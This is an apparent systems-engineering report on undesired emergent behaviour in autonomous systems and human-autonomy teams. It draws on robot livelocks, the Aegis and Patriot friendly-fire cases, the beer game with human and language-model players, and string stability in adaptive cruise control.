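# Undesired emergent behaviour in autonomous systems and human-autonomy teams

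## Emergent behaviour, autonomy and human-autonomy teams

Emergent behaviour is behaviour of a whole system that arises from interactions among its parts and that no part shows on its own. Examples include traffic jams and starlings turning together as a flock. Engineers build systems partly to obtain emergent behaviour, such as the flight of an aircraft, which no single component can achieve. Undesired emergent behaviour interferes with the system's purpose or makes it less safe, and it can occur even when every part works exactly as designed. The subject belongs to systems engineering, but it now also concerns anyone who puts machines that choose their own actions into a warehouse, a hospital or an airspace, where they interact with one another and with people.

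### Systems, parts and interactions

Axelsson (2022), in *What Systems Engineers Should Know About Emergence*, describes a system as a set of elements arranged in a particular way. Each element has its own properties and behaviours, and can itself be a system. For example, a delivery robot is a system of motors, cameras and software, and is also part of a hospital's delivery fleet. Engineers choose which level to treat as the system to suit their purpose, so two engineers with different purposes may choose differently and notice different emergent behaviour.

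An interaction is any effect that one part of a system has on another, such as sending it a message, drawing on a shared battery or blocking its path. Coupling is how much, and how fast, one part's action changes what another part does. Some properties of a system do not depend on interactions. Its weight, for example, is the sum of the weights of its parts, however they are arranged. But traffic flow on a road network depends on how drivers respond to each other's speeds and routes.

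*Increasingly-Autonomous CPS* (Hugues and Cancila, 2022) sorts emergent behaviour into desired, undesired and not yet specified, a classification it credits to Joseph Sifakis and co-authors. *Looking back and forward* (Cavalcante, Batista and Oquendo, 2024) gives an example of desired behaviour in a flock of drones owned by several city councils. The drones fly together to a flood zone, then split into smaller flocks to watch different districts. Each drone steers only by its neighbours, without a plan for the whole flock. The behaviour would be undesired if the same steering rules crowded every drone over one district and left the next unwatched.

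Until someone decides how a system should behave in a given situation, a tester has nothing to compare its behaviour with. For example, Harel, Marron and Sifakis (2019), in *Autonomics*, ask how a valet-parking robot will react if somebody chases it, yelling, to make it stop. Hugues and Cancila also report a broader definition, under which a property is emergent if it was missing from the original test specifications. That seems too broad, because it would include a requirement that someone forgot to write for a single part. The word is more useful when it refers to interactions.

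The word "emergent" is also used for two things outside the subject of this report: the abilities that appear as language models get larger, and "emergent misalignment", the broad misbehaviour that a single model can show after retraining on a narrow task.

### Weak emergence

Philosophers distinguish several strengths of emergence. In the weakest, a whole has a kind of property that its parts cannot have, as a circle is round although its points have no shape. In strong emergence, nobody could deduce the behaviour of the whole from its parts, even in principle. The philosopher Mark Bedau finds that idea "uncomfortably like magic" and sees no use for it in working science. He gave the standard definition of an intermediate kind, which is the one that matters for engineers.

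*Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 1997) defines weak emergence for a system made of small parts, where a rule D fixes how the state of each part changes from one moment to the next. A large-scale state P of the system is weakly emergent if and only if P can be derived from D and the system's external conditions, but only by simulation. External conditions include the starting state and any input from outside. Simulation means applying D repeatedly and checking whether P occurs.

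Bedau's example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours were alive at the previous step, and a living cell dies if fewer than two or more than three were. One starting pattern of five living cells, the R pentomino, spreads in a disorderly way. After 100 steps the grid holds five stable blocks, a blinking figure, one "glider" that travels diagonally, and some unstable debris. After 150 steps there are three blocks and two gliders, and the pattern is still growing. Although these simple rules make up the whole of D, Bedau knew of no way to find out whether the pattern would grow for ever except to run the game.

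Someone can know everything about a system's parts and still not know how the whole will behave until they run it. A simulation shows only what happens under the conditions it was given, so each new starting pattern needs its own run.

Under Bedau's strict definition, even a calculator of superhuman speed would have to work through the simulation step by step. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* discusses the objection that needing a simulation is a fact only about what people can know, not about the world itself, and tries to answer it. Engineers can mostly ignore this dispute. Axelsson treats emergence as a matter of degree that depends on the observer's knowledge and computing power. If the full calculation would take more time or money than a project has, he argues, its engineers must proceed as though the behaviour could not be derived from the parts. Weak emergence is useful here in its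 practical sense, as behaviour that follows from the parts but that people can in practice find only by running or simulating the whole.

### Undesired emergence and component faults

A component fault occurs when one part fails to meet its specification, as when a gear cracks or a program crashes. Engineers can find that part and replace it, but undesired emergent behaviour may occur without any faulty part.

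*Designing for Emergent Security in Heterogeneous Human-Machine Teams* (2019) mathematically analyses systems in which machine schedulers and self-interested people both make decisions. The machines schedule optimally and are "socially aware", meaning that they take into account how their choices affect everyone else. In some of these systems, the people's costs still rise significantly. Hugues and Cancila describe a more everyday example, in which a robot must carry an object through a building without a map and recognise the person who should receive it. The navigation software explores so much that it drains the battery, and the delivery fails. The software and the battery both work, but the designers allotted energy badly between functions that different teams may have built.

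Real accidents usually involve both faults and interactions. Hugues and Cancila's main example of emergence is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which did involve interaction. The control panel showed that the command to close a relief valve had been sent, but the valve had stayed open, and the operators reasoned correctly enough from wrong information. However, the stuck valve was an ordinary fault, and maintenance had left another valve shut that should have been open. Because the faults and interactions compounded each other, the accident is weak evidence for what interactions can do alone.

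Cases with no fault matter because much safety practice is poorly suited to them. The standards that Hugues and Cancila review usually analyse an accident as a combination of basic failure events, each with a probability. When nothing has failed, there is no event to assign a probability to. Adding protection can also create new problems. A detector for faults or attacks will sometimes raise a false alarm, and the system may then overreact.

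### Automation, autonomy and teams

Automation carries out a fixed response to conditions its designers listed. For example, an interlock stops a lift from moving while its door is open. An autonomous system chooses its own actions towards a given goal, in situations its designers did not list individually. The American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics report *Autonomous Aerospace Systems Research & Development Priorities* (2025) defines an autonomous aerospace system as one that achieves goals "within delegated and bounded authority", with little or no outside control.

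Both can sit inside one machine. AIAA compares the layers of an autonomous aircraft to ranks in an army. The mission layer resembles a general, who turns broad aims into a plan. The guidance layer is the lieutenant, who picks routes. The control layer is the private, who follows orders, and most people would call that layer automated. Harel and colleagues give a more exact test. A system behaves autonomously if it does five things with little or no help:

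- perceive its surroundings
- keep an up-to-date model of them
- choose which goals matter now
- plan how to reach those goals
- adapt its goals and methods over time

None of this requires machine learning, and plenty of AI systems only advise.

Supervising such a machine differs from teaming with it. In one common arrangement, "human in the loop", the machine waits for a person's approval. In another, "human on the loop", it acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. Teaming goes far beyond both because it rests on partnership and two-way interaction, according to Cleland-Huang, Agrawal and Vierhauser (2022) in *Extending MAPE-K to support Human-Machine Teaming*. A human-autonomy team consists of people and autonomous systems that depend on each other's actions to reach a shared goal. *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2022) points out that placing an operator beside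 a clever machine does not create a team, which arises from the relation between the person, the machine and the work at hand. *Assured Autonomy* (2020) likewise describes the machines in a team as interdependent with its other members, although the word "autonomous" suggests independence.

Harel and colleagues describe a hypothetical factory vehicle that hands a delicate package to a worker. The vehicle has to signal that it is ready to hand over the package, check that the worker has a firm hold, and only then let go. The worker has to read the signal and respond. Each has to wait for the other's signals and can misread them.

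Timing adds to the difficulty. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (2025) describes person and machine as running separate cycles of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, possibly at very different speeds. A fast machine may change its plan several times before its human partner has finished responding to the original one.

### Why testing the parts is not enough

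Suppose a system contains five agents (parts that pursue their own goals), and each can be in one of six modes, such as waiting, moving or recharging. A tester who examines the agents separately has 5 × 6 = 30 modes to check. But the system as a whole has 6<sup>5</sup> = 7,776 possible combinations of modes.

Testing agents in pairs misses any behaviour that takes three agents to produce. Five agents with six modes each form ten pairs, and each pair has 36 joint modes, so 360 tests cover every pair. The full team has 7,776 joint modes, and adding a sixth agent raises that to 46,656. The order of joint modes also matters, and five agents have about 60 million possible sequences of two joint modes.

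Most joint modes are harmless, and many can never occur, but it is difficult to know which. Bedau, in *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, gives the general reason why the 30 separate tests cannot settle this. When a part's next state depends on its neighbours, knowing how it behaves alone, or in a few simple settings, is not enough to predict how it will behave in all settings.

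Constraints on how a model's parts interact can drastically reduce the number of possible scenarios. Giammarco (2018), a systems engineer who uses software that lists every sequence of events a model allows up to a set limit, presented a small model with 224 possible scenarios without such constraints and six with them. An engineer who writes only the constrained model never sees the other 218, and will not know which of them the real system can still produce. Giammarco (2022), in *Acquisition Decision Support with Monterey Phoenix*, reports that methods biased towards known and wanted behaviour regularly underestimate the number of possibilities.

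### Two robots in a corridor

In a simple example, two identical delivery robots travel in opposite directions along a hospital corridor, where parked beds have narrowed one stretch to the width of a single robot. Each robot has two modes. It can advance into the narrow stretch or give way by backing out of it. Once a second, both robots check what the other is doing and apply the same rule, which is to give way if the other is advancing and advance if the other is giving way.

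The rule is polite and sensible. It also has only two possible inputs, so a tester can check it completely. Facing an advancing robot, the robot under test gives way. Facing one that gives way, it advances. It passes both tests. Now put the two robots together:

| Robot 1 now | Robot 2 now | Robot 1 next | Robot 2 next | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advance | Give way | Advance | Give way | Robot 1 passes |
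| Give way | Advance | Give way | Advance | Robot 2 passes |
| Advance | Advance | Give way | Give way | Both back out |
| Give way | Give way | Advance | Advance | Both enter again |

If one robot reaches the narrow stretch a moment early, the pair starts in one of the top two rows and the rule works. If they arrive together, both advance. Each detects the other advancing, so both back out. Each then detects the other giving way, so both advance again, and the pair is back where it was two seconds earlier. Nothing in the rule breaks this cycle, so the medicines do not arrive, and neither robot has a fault to log. Computer scientists call this a livelock, in which the parts keep acting but the system makes no progress.

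One can see the problem in the table when there are only two robots, but would need a simulation to find it with twenty robots moving at different speeds and on different floors.

A fix has to break the symmetry between the robots. Suppose each robot, after backing out, tosses a fair coin to choose between a short pause and a long one. Half the time the pauses differ, and the robot with the short pause goes through. The chance that the pair is still stuck after *n* rounds is (1/2)<sup>*n*</sup>, or less than one in a thousand after ten. But if the manufacturer gave both robots the same random-number generator with the same starting value, their coin tosses always match and the livelock returns. Inspecting only one robot therefore cannot show whether the fix works, because that depends on whether the other robot produces the same sequence of tosses.

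### The claim about human organisations

Two people who meet in a corridor may also keep stepping the same way, but this rarely lasts, because one of them soon laughs or says "after you". They share assumptions about what is going on, which researchers call common ground, and they correct the misunderstanding as they go, which is called repair. A robot can do this only to the extent that its designers built it to.

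Several institutions raise a broader concern based on the same contrast. The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), which advises the US government, warns that once machines take over the thinking, systems will need explicit assurance against failures that human training and common sense used to prevent, and that machines with the same design and training are likely to fail in identical ways. AIAA observes that aerospace systems still rely largely on people to handle events that no designer foresaw, and that one agent's unintended behaviour can stop others from reaching a safe outcome. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, notes that military plans assume that systems have a tacit ability to share an environment. It recommends standards for machine behaviour as thorough as those for training human operators.

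These are informed judgements, not based on counts of how often people and machines go wrong under similar conditions. Organisations of people also have jams, panics and misunderstandings. The claim to examine is therefore that autonomous systems and human-autonomy teams are more prone to undesired emergent behaviour than organisations of people doing similar tasks under similar pressure.

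## What keeps human organisations in check

People stop many bad interactions without being told to. For example, a nurse who sees two porters pushing beds towards the same doorway calls out, and one of them waits. No procedure covers this and nobody records it, so an outsider can't tell that it happened. The argument that autonomous systems are more prone to undesired emergent behaviour than human organisations depends on small interventions like this one. They draw on six checks: common ground, tacit norms, repair by conversation, refusal and escalation, personal accountability, and slack combined with a slow pace. Designers who replace people with machines have to build substitutes for these checks or do without them.

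### Common ground and tacit norms

Common ground helps prevent problems because team members know which assumptions they share. For example, a porter who hears that an operating theatre is running late knows that the next patient should stay on the ward. The speaker counts on the porter knowing this, so neither has to spell out the plan.

*A Framework to Manage the Complex Organization of Collaborating* (Johnson, Hourizi and colleagues, 2010) sets out what groups of autonomous systems would need in order to work together, starting from how people do it. In a small group, each member can often follow every other member's goals, tasks and resources. This gets harder as the group grows, because five people form 10 pairs but fifty form 1,225. In a group of fifty, most members understand a few colleagues well and have only a rough picture of the rest, so this check weakens with size among people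 too.

Autonomous systems have shared data instead of common ground, such as a map, a message format or a list of who is doing which job. This data can be more exact than what people know about each other, but it includes only what the designers thought to include. Two robots may exchange their positions to the centimetre without either having a record of what the other predicts will happen next.

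Tacit norms are rules that people follow although nobody wrote them down, such as not leaving a trolley in front of the lift that the resuscitation team uses. *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (Sparrow, Tate and colleagues, 2018), the IDA paper behind the warning about explicit assurance, explains that when these norms are lost, somebody has to test for each failure that training and common sense used to prevent. But the possible combinations of inputs, memory contents, missions and actions are too many to test even a representative sample, and statistics cannot solve this because nobody knows how often each situation will arise. Ordinary testing does work for some automatic devices, such as anti-lock brakes, which respond to a simple threshold on one well-understood sensor.

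*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) examines how weapons that choose their own targets could fail. One of its examples, from ordinary fighter aircraft, shows that testing can miss the effects of even a well-known condition. On their first deployment to the Pacific, eight F-22s lost all their onboard computer systems when they crossed the international date line.

### Repair, refusal and escalation

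Repair begins when somebody notices that common ground has failed. *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* (2023) brings together field studies of hospitals, emergency services, transport control rooms and military operations. These studies found that people step in and out of each other's roles as needed, even without training for them. They can do this because they stay alert to their colleagues' work while seeming absorbed in their own. People can therefore notice problems that are outside their own jobs.

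Johnson and colleagues regard conflict as inseparable from collaboration, and want autonomous systems to be able to avoid it, identify it and resolve it, if necessary by renegotiating who does what. People do this in ordinary conversation, but in a machine someone has to specify each ability. Identifying conflict looks hardest, because the machine has to allow for the possibility that its own understanding of the joint task is wrong. The two robots in the hospital corridor had no way to detect that they had already given way six times. Agents built on language models can question each other in plain English, which brings them closer to what people can do, but a fluent exchange does not guarantee that either agent has noticed the error.

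People in an organisation can stop a bad interaction from spreading by refusing to go along with it or by escalating it. A clerk who receives an order for ten times the usual quantity can decline it, ask why, or take it to a manager. A program will normally pass on any order that satisfies the checks its designers wrote. Designers usually substitute limits on authority and automatic shutdowns for human refusal and escalation, but these block only the problems that somebody foresaw.

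Designers often keep a person in reserve for everything else. Scharre notes that this person may not learn that the system is failing until after it has failed, so their value is in limiting the damage. Even that depends on speed. A steering wheel and brake are useful to an attentive driver in a slow autonomous car, but Scharre calls them "merely the illusion of control" for an inattentive driver at motorway speed in dense traffic.

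### Accountability and slack

People who expect to answer for an outcome have a reason to check before acting. A machine has no career to lose, but it keeps a log, and its manufacturer or operator may have to answer for what the log shows. Somebody first has to establish what went wrong, and Sparrow and colleagues explain why that is difficult. A wrong action may come from a bad sensor, from misperceiving what is present, from faulty reasoning about it or from a poor choice among the options, and an investigator cannot tell which from the action alone.

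The wrong people can also be held accountable. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes the British Post Office scandal, in which a faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters. Those in charge found it easier to believe that hundreds of sub-postmasters were stealing than that the software was wrong. Fear of blame can also lead people to hide mistakes that their colleagues need to know about. Accountability seems the least dependable of the six checks.

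Slack is spare time, stock or staff between an action and its consequences. It loosens coupling, so a mistake in one place does not immediately force a response in another, and it gives the other checks time to work. Much of the slack in human organisations exists because people are slow. Scharre uses the term "damage potential" for the harm a misbehaving system can do before anyone corrects it. For a weapon, this depends on how dangerous it is, how fast it fires, how much ammunition it carries, how far it can reach and how long correction takes. Automation often makes a system faster without shortening the time needed to correct it.

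*Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018) describes a use of face recognition that depends on slack, in this case the time to check each alarm. South Wales Police used the technology at 15 public events and found 234 people with outstanding warrants, but the system also raised 2,451 false alarms, 91.3% of all its alarms. Dietterich thinks a force could cope with that if people checked every alarm, but an officer who receives one from a body camera while confronting someone believed to be armed has no time to check it.

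Engineers can also build slack into a machine by limiting how often it acts, and a company can remove its own slack by cutting stock and staff.

### High-reliability organisations

Some organisations run dangerous technology for years with very few accidents. Todd LaPorte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and their collaborators studied nuclear power plants, aircraft carriers and the electricity grid to find out how, and called them high-reliability organisations. Dietterich summarises the five attributes that this research identified:

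- **Preoccupation with failure.** Staff study near misses, report every mistake, and treat a quiet period as a sign that they are not looking hard enough.
- **Reluctance to simplify.** The organisation mixes different kinds of expertise so that any event gets several interpretations, and it holds frequent adversarial reviews.
- **Sensitivity to operations.** A small group always knows the current situation in depth, and keeps asking whether the known inputs explain what the system is doing.
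- **Commitment to resilience.** Teams practise being surprised, and rehearse putting familiar procedures together in new ways.
- **Under-specified structures.** People decide matters within their own expertise, and anyone can raise an alarm and halt operations.

Several of the six checks appear here in a trained form. The right to halt operations is a form of refusal and escalation, and practised improvisation is a form of repair. But these organisations need drills, reviews and extra staff to keep these checks working, which weakens the idea that people supply them without added effort or resources. Common sense may be enough to sort out two beds at a doorway, but on an aircraft carrier it has to be constantly maintained.

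Dietterich concludes that people and AI should form a high-reliability organisation together. The software would watch for anomalies in its own behaviour and in the team's, combine diverse models so that one model's error does not determine the outcome, and have the power to halt operations if it detected overconfidence or complacency. He also argues against deploying AI where the surrounding organisation cannot reach high reliability. He proposes these measures in a short note and does not test them.

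### Aegis and Patriot

The US Navy and Army use similar air-defence systems, which allows a rare comparison between the two organisations. The Navy's Aegis and the Army's Patriot both track aircraft and missiles by radar, and both can identify a target and fire at it without human input. Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018) contrasts the two services' habits, and Kahn and colleagues give the details.

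Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default mode, partly because a ballistic missile leaves very little time for a decision. Critics said training consisted of rote drills and gave crews little practice in judgement. Operators also had a reason to trust the system because it had performed well in the 1991 Gulf War. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot was involved in three friendly-fire incidents. In two of them the system misclassified coalition aircraft, and three airmen died. In some of the incidents Patriot was in its semi-automatic mode, which required a person to confirm the engagement, but the operators had learned to approve what the machine proposed. One researcher described a semi-automatic system with badly trained staff as "de facto a fully automated system".

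On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors help identify a radar contact, and they can do this by hand even when the system is in an autonomous mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warned that the equipment for telling friend from foe might well be malfunctioning.

However, Aegis was also involved in the worst accident of all, in 1988, when the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. Aegis had correctly shown a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian vessels at the time, mistakenly reported a descending military aircraft.

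The dates make this a less clear counterexample. The sceptical training manual appeared three years after the shootdown, and Dietterich, citing Scharre's book, reports that the Navy adopted high-reliability practices on Aegis cruisers in response to the shootdown. The accident may therefore have led to the better habits. That reading favours the Navy's approach, but the evidence is inconclusive because it covers only two systems and a handful of incidents, with different threats and different amounts of time to decide.

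Ding offers a rival explanation in *Machine Failing* (2024). He argues that theories of military accidents focus too much on the battlefield and neglect software design decisions made decades earlier, often by contractors who heard little from the eventual users. His cases include both the *Vincennes* and the 2003 Patriot incidents. If he is right, some of what looks like a difference in crew culture originated in how the systems were procured.

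Both systems are also simpler than many that engineers now call autonomous. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from an American AI-policy group, notes that both run on deterministic if-then code, so engineers can in principle trace why an input produced a particular output. A crew that has trouble supervising such a system is unlikely to find a learning system easier to supervise.

### Normal accidents and practical drift

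The case against the claim begins with *Normal Accidents* (1984), which the sociologist Charles Perrow published after the failure at Three Mile Island. He argued that catastrophic accidents are unavoidable in a system that is both complex and tightly coupled. Complexity allows small failures to combine in ways nobody anticipated, and tight coupling spreads the result before anyone understands it. Perrow thought better management could not fully prevent such accidents, because one organisation could not meet the needs of both properties. Unexpected combinations require people on the spot who are free to improvise, while tight coupling requires central control and exact obedience.

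His argument is about the structure of the system, whether people or machines operate it. If he is right, replacing the people with machines matters less than how complex and tightly coupled the work is.

Scott Snook, a former US Army officer, showed how an organisation can lose its checks gradually. His book *Friendly Fire* (2000) examines an accident in April 1994, when two American F-15s shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq and killed 26 people. A radar aircraft's crew was responsible for tracking all the aircraft. Snook attributes the accident to practical drift, in which each group slowly adapts the written procedures to its daily work. The helicopter crews, the fighter pilots and the radar crew had all developed habits that made sense for their own work. The helicopters, for instance, were using a different radio frequency and identification code from the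 ones the fighters expected. While the groups rarely depended on one another, nobody noticed how far their practices had diverged. On the day of the accident they did, and each group assumed that the others were still following the original rules.

Drift complicates the argument from the six checks because it comes from the same flexibility that makes repair possible. When people depart from the written procedure to solve an immediate problem, they also create a new local habit, whereas fixed software applies the same rule year after year. Tacit norms can also contradict each other across an organisation, and people can all wrongly believe that they share the same understanding.

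### The beer game

The best evidence that sensible people can produce harmful emergent behaviour comes from a classroom exercise. Sterman (1987), in *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, analysed the Beer Distribution Game, in which four players run a supply chain as retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory. Each week, every player ships beer to the customer below and decides how much to order from the supplier above. Orders and deliveries take several weeks to arrive. A case in stock costs $0.50 a week and a case owed to a customer costs $1.00. The players try to minimise the team's total cost, but they may not communicate, and only the retailer sees what the public buys.

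Customers buy four cases a week until week 5, when demand rises to eight and stays there for the rest of the game. Sterman used the 11 games out of 48 that had reliable records, which gave him 44 players, including students and senior executives. He compared their costs with those of a simple ordering rule that used the best settings he could find and only the information the players had.

| | Customers | Retailer | Wholesaler | Distributor | Factory |
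|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak order (cases a week) | 8 | 15 | 19 | 27 | 32 |
| Variance of orders | 1.6 | 13 | 23 | 45 | 72 |
| Average cost | – | $383 | $635 | $630 | $380 |
| Cost under the simple rule | – | $46 | $50 | $54 | $54 |

Teams spent $2,028 on average, about ten times the $204 that the rule would have cost. Orders and stocks rose and fell in cycles of about 21 weeks, although demand had changed only once. The swings grew at each step away from the customer, a pattern known as the bullwhip effect. The discarded games tended to be slightly more extreme, so including them would, if anything, have made the results worse.

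The mechanism lies in how players treated beer that they had ordered but not yet received. Sterman found that this formula accounted for an average of 71% of the variation in their orders:

order = expected demand + α × (target − stock − β × beer on order)

Orders cannot fall below zero. α is the share of the shortfall that a player tries to correct each week, and β is the share of the beer on order that the player takes into account. Under the best settings, β is 1. The players' average was 0.34, and only five of the 44 had a β above two-thirds. Sterman compares ignoring the beer on order to ordering another dinner each time the waiter passes because the first has not yet arrived. One factory manager had an α of 0.65 and a β of zero, and beer took three weeks to arrive. The manager therefore ordered about two-thirds of the shortfall three times, roughly twice what was missing in total, before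 any of it arrived. Weekly orders reached 50 cases, and the factory later had 69 unwanted cases in stock.

When players were asked afterwards to sketch customer demand, most drew a large wave. They blamed customers for swings they had created themselves, and some refused to believe the true figures. This also matters for accountability, because players who cannot see their own part in the problem have no reason to change what they do.

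Uncertainty about demand does not explain the result. Croson and Donohue (2006), in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, told every player how demand was distributed and removed the usual operational causes, but the bullwhip effect still occurred.

*Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) gave each position in the same game to an agent built on a language model and compared the results with those of more than 100 students. Older models had roughly double the students' costs. Without any special help, GPT-5 mini had costs 33% lower than the students', and Qwen-3 4B had costs 77% lower. The best arrangement lowered costs by up to 80%, but it included a budget limit and shared data on customer demand, which players in the classic game do not have. The 77% figure is therefore the fairer comparison, and it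 is direct evidence against a general claim that machines do worse than people.

Results varied widely between identical runs. Over 30 runs with GPT-5 mini, the mean cost was 3,927 and the highest was 8,644. The reported savings imply an average of roughly 6,000 to 7,000 for the students, so the model's worst run cost more than a typical student team. Qwen-3 4B's worst run cost 2,847, well below that average, but its orders still varied between runs, and this variation grew towards the factory and over the weeks. Long and colleagues call this the agent bullwhip. Taking a majority vote among 100 answers for each order did not remove it, which suggests that it came from the agents' ordering policy and not from random noise. *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) also found a bullwhip effect in teams of language-model agents, though with much lower order variance than in human teams.

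### Replies to the case against

A defender of the claim can answer that the beer game removes most of the checks that keep organisations safe, because players cannot talk, refuse an order, call a manager or pause. On this view, it is unsurprising that Sterman's players did badly.

That account fits the experiment, but conversation might not have solved the problem. Real managers can telephone their suppliers, yet Sterman found the same pattern in American industrial production from 1947 to 1987. Output of materials varied around its trend by 10.0%, compared with 6.2% for consumer goods. He suggested that managers do not know what their competitors have ordered or are building, rather than that they forget their own orders. The checks seem to work among people who share a workplace, and to be much weaker between firms that have no reason to tell each other their plans.

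High-reliability organisations offer a counterargument to Perrow. Aircraft carriers and nuclear submarines are complex and tightly coupled, yet some have excellent safety records. Researchers in this tradition also observed that organisations can switch between centralised and decentralised authority, which Perrow thought impossible. But they chose organisations already known for safety. To learn whether the five attributes make organisations safe, one would also need to know how many organisations with those attributes had disasters anyway. And when disasters are rare, even decades without one are weak evidence of how likely the next one is.

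A third reply is that lasting organisations have survived a long process of selection. Over generations of accidents in navies, railways and hospitals, some of the worst arrangements disappeared and others changed after an inquiry, as the Navy's did after the *Vincennes*. Today's procedures and habits reflect lessons that nobody could have worked out in advance and that a new fleet of robots lacks.

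This argument has some merit, but it describes a difference in age between human organisations and autonomous systems. It implies that one should compare a new autonomous system with a newly formed human organisation, which may also perform badly. Machines could also go through selection, perhaps faster, since engineers can run thousands of simulated years and install each correction in every copy. However, a fleet of identical machines has little of the variety that selection needs.

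The beer game also shows where selection fails. Competition has long punished badly run firms, yet the oscillations remained in the production figures. Competition removes individual firms, but the oscillation is a property of the whole supply chain, and even a firm that manages its own stock perfectly may suffer from it. Selection should therefore work best against trouble that stays inside one organisation and happens often enough for people to learn from it.

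### The narrower claim

People are not reliably better than autonomous systems at avoiding undesired emergent behaviour, and some machines already do better in a task with long delays that isolates people. The remaining claim is that people who can see one another's work, talk, refuse and take their time will stop a harmful interaction sooner than autonomous systems will, unless the systems' designers have built working substitutes for those checks. This advantage should be greatest in small groups within one organisation and in situations that nobody foresaw. It should shrink as the work speeds up or spreads across many organisations. Mixed teams may or may not have it, since the Patriot crews included people who were in a position to object but had learned not to.

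To test this, an experiment could give the same task to all-human, all-machine and mixed teams, with the same information, delays, costs and preparation. Each kind of team would work both with its members isolated, as in the beer game, and with them able to question or refuse an order, appeal to a supervisor or pause the task. Some runs would include a surprise that neither the trainers nor the programmers had prepared for. The experimenters would count how often a harmful pattern began, measure how long it lasted, and report the worst runs as well as the average. If the narrower claim is right, restoring the checks should shorten the harmful episodes much more for the human teams than for the machines. If the machines gain just as much, the advantage comes from the channels for raising objections rather than from the people, and engineers can build such channels for machines.

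Laboratory studies partly address this question by comparing all-human teams with mixed teams, and by comparing how bias passes between two people with how it passes between a person and a machine. A version of the beer game that lets players talk would be an inexpensive first experiment.

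## Disturbances that grow along a chain of automated systems

In a line of cars, changes in speed can grow from one driver to the next, as orders did along the supply chain in the beer game. One driver brakes slightly, the next brakes harder, and several cars back a driver has to stop. A line of vehicles is string stable if a disturbance does not grow from one vehicle to the next. This is a property of the whole line, so a car that follows its leader safely may still be part of an unstable line. For a simple controller, a short calculation gives the exact threshold at which disturbances start to grow.

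### How a ripple grows

Suppose every car has the same controller, which tries to stay T seconds behind the car in front. If the distance between them is g, the controller aims for a speed of g/T, because a car at that speed covers the distance in T seconds. The car cannot change speed instantly, so it approaches this target with a lag τ, which is the time it takes to make up about 63% of the difference. If v is the car's speed and u is the speed of the car in front, then:

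τ × dv/dt = g/T − v

dg/dt = u − v

Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives an equation for speed alone, in which K stands for 1/T:

τ × d²v/dt² + dv/dt = K(u − v)

Now let the speed of the car in front ripple gently up and down. The follower's speed ripples at the same frequency, but the ripple may be larger or smaller. The Laplace transform, which replaces each d/dt with a symbol s, gives the ratio between the two:

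G(s) = K / (τs² + s + K)

For a ripple of ω radians per second, s = iω, where i is the square root of −1. The size of the ratio, called the gain, then follows from:

|G|² = K² / [K² + ω²(1 − 2Kτ + τ²ω²)]

A ripple grows if the denominator is smaller than K², which requires the expression in round brackets to be negative. That expression is lowest for very slow ripples, where it approaches 1 − 2Kτ. So no ripple grows if and only if 2Kτ is at most 1. Since K = 1/T, this means the time gap must be at least twice the lag (T ≥ 2τ).

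With a lag of one second, the formula gives these results:

| Time gap T | Highest gain per car | Period of the worst ripple | Size at the tenth follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 1.51 | 5 s | 62 times the original |
| 1.0 s | 1.155 | 9 s | 4.2 times |
| 1.5 s | 1.033 | 15 s | 1.4 times |
| 2.0 s | no growth | – | never larger than the original |

At a time gap of one second, a nine-second ripple of 2 mph in the leader's speed grows to more than 8 mph at the tenth follower. At two seconds, each car reduces the same ripple to about 71% of its size, leaving 3% of the original by the tenth. The formula holds only for small ripples. Real cars would come to a standstill, or a driver would step in, long before a ripple grew to 62 times its original size.

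Every car in this calculation works properly. Behind a leader at constant speed, a single car settles at the right speed and distance for any positive lag and time gap, so every row of the table would pass a test that checks only whether the car settles. To find the problem, a tester has to vary the leader's speed and compare the two ripples, which differ by only 3% at a time gap of 1.5 seconds.

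### Human drivers on a ring

Human drivers also amplify disturbances. In 2008 Sugiyama and colleagues in Japan published an experiment with 22 cars on a single-lane circuit 230 metres long, with no junctions or bottlenecks. The drivers set off at a steady 30 km/h, and traffic flowed smoothly at first. Eventually a wave travelled backwards around the ring, as the mathematics magazine Plus reported in *Physical demonstration of mathematical traffic model*. Some cars almost stopped, and others sped up to 40 km/h to catch up with the car in front.

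Each car had about 10.5 metres of road, including its own length. If a typical car was 4.5 metres long, the time gap at 30 km/h was about 0.7 seconds, and the formula predicts growing ripples for any lag above 0.36 seconds. Human drivers don't follow the formula exactly, but few can respond that quickly to a small change in the speed of the car ahead.

Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017), in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, repeated the experiment in Arizona on a 260-metre ring with 21 or 22 cars. Waves appeared in all three runs, after 55 to 161 seconds. However, they had told the drivers to emphasise catching up whenever a gap opened, so that nobody would deliberately smooth out the waves. The waves therefore reflect impatient rush-hour driving, and more relaxed drivers might have produced smaller ones.

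### Commercial cruise control

Adaptive cruise control automatically adjusts a car's speed to keep a set time gap from the car ahead. In *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019) tested seven 2018 car models from two manufacturers over more than 1,200 miles of driving. In most tests, one car followed a leader that changed speed on a fixed schedule. From the recordings, they fitted a mathematical model of each car at its shortest gap setting and another at its longest, and all 14 mathematical models were string unstable.

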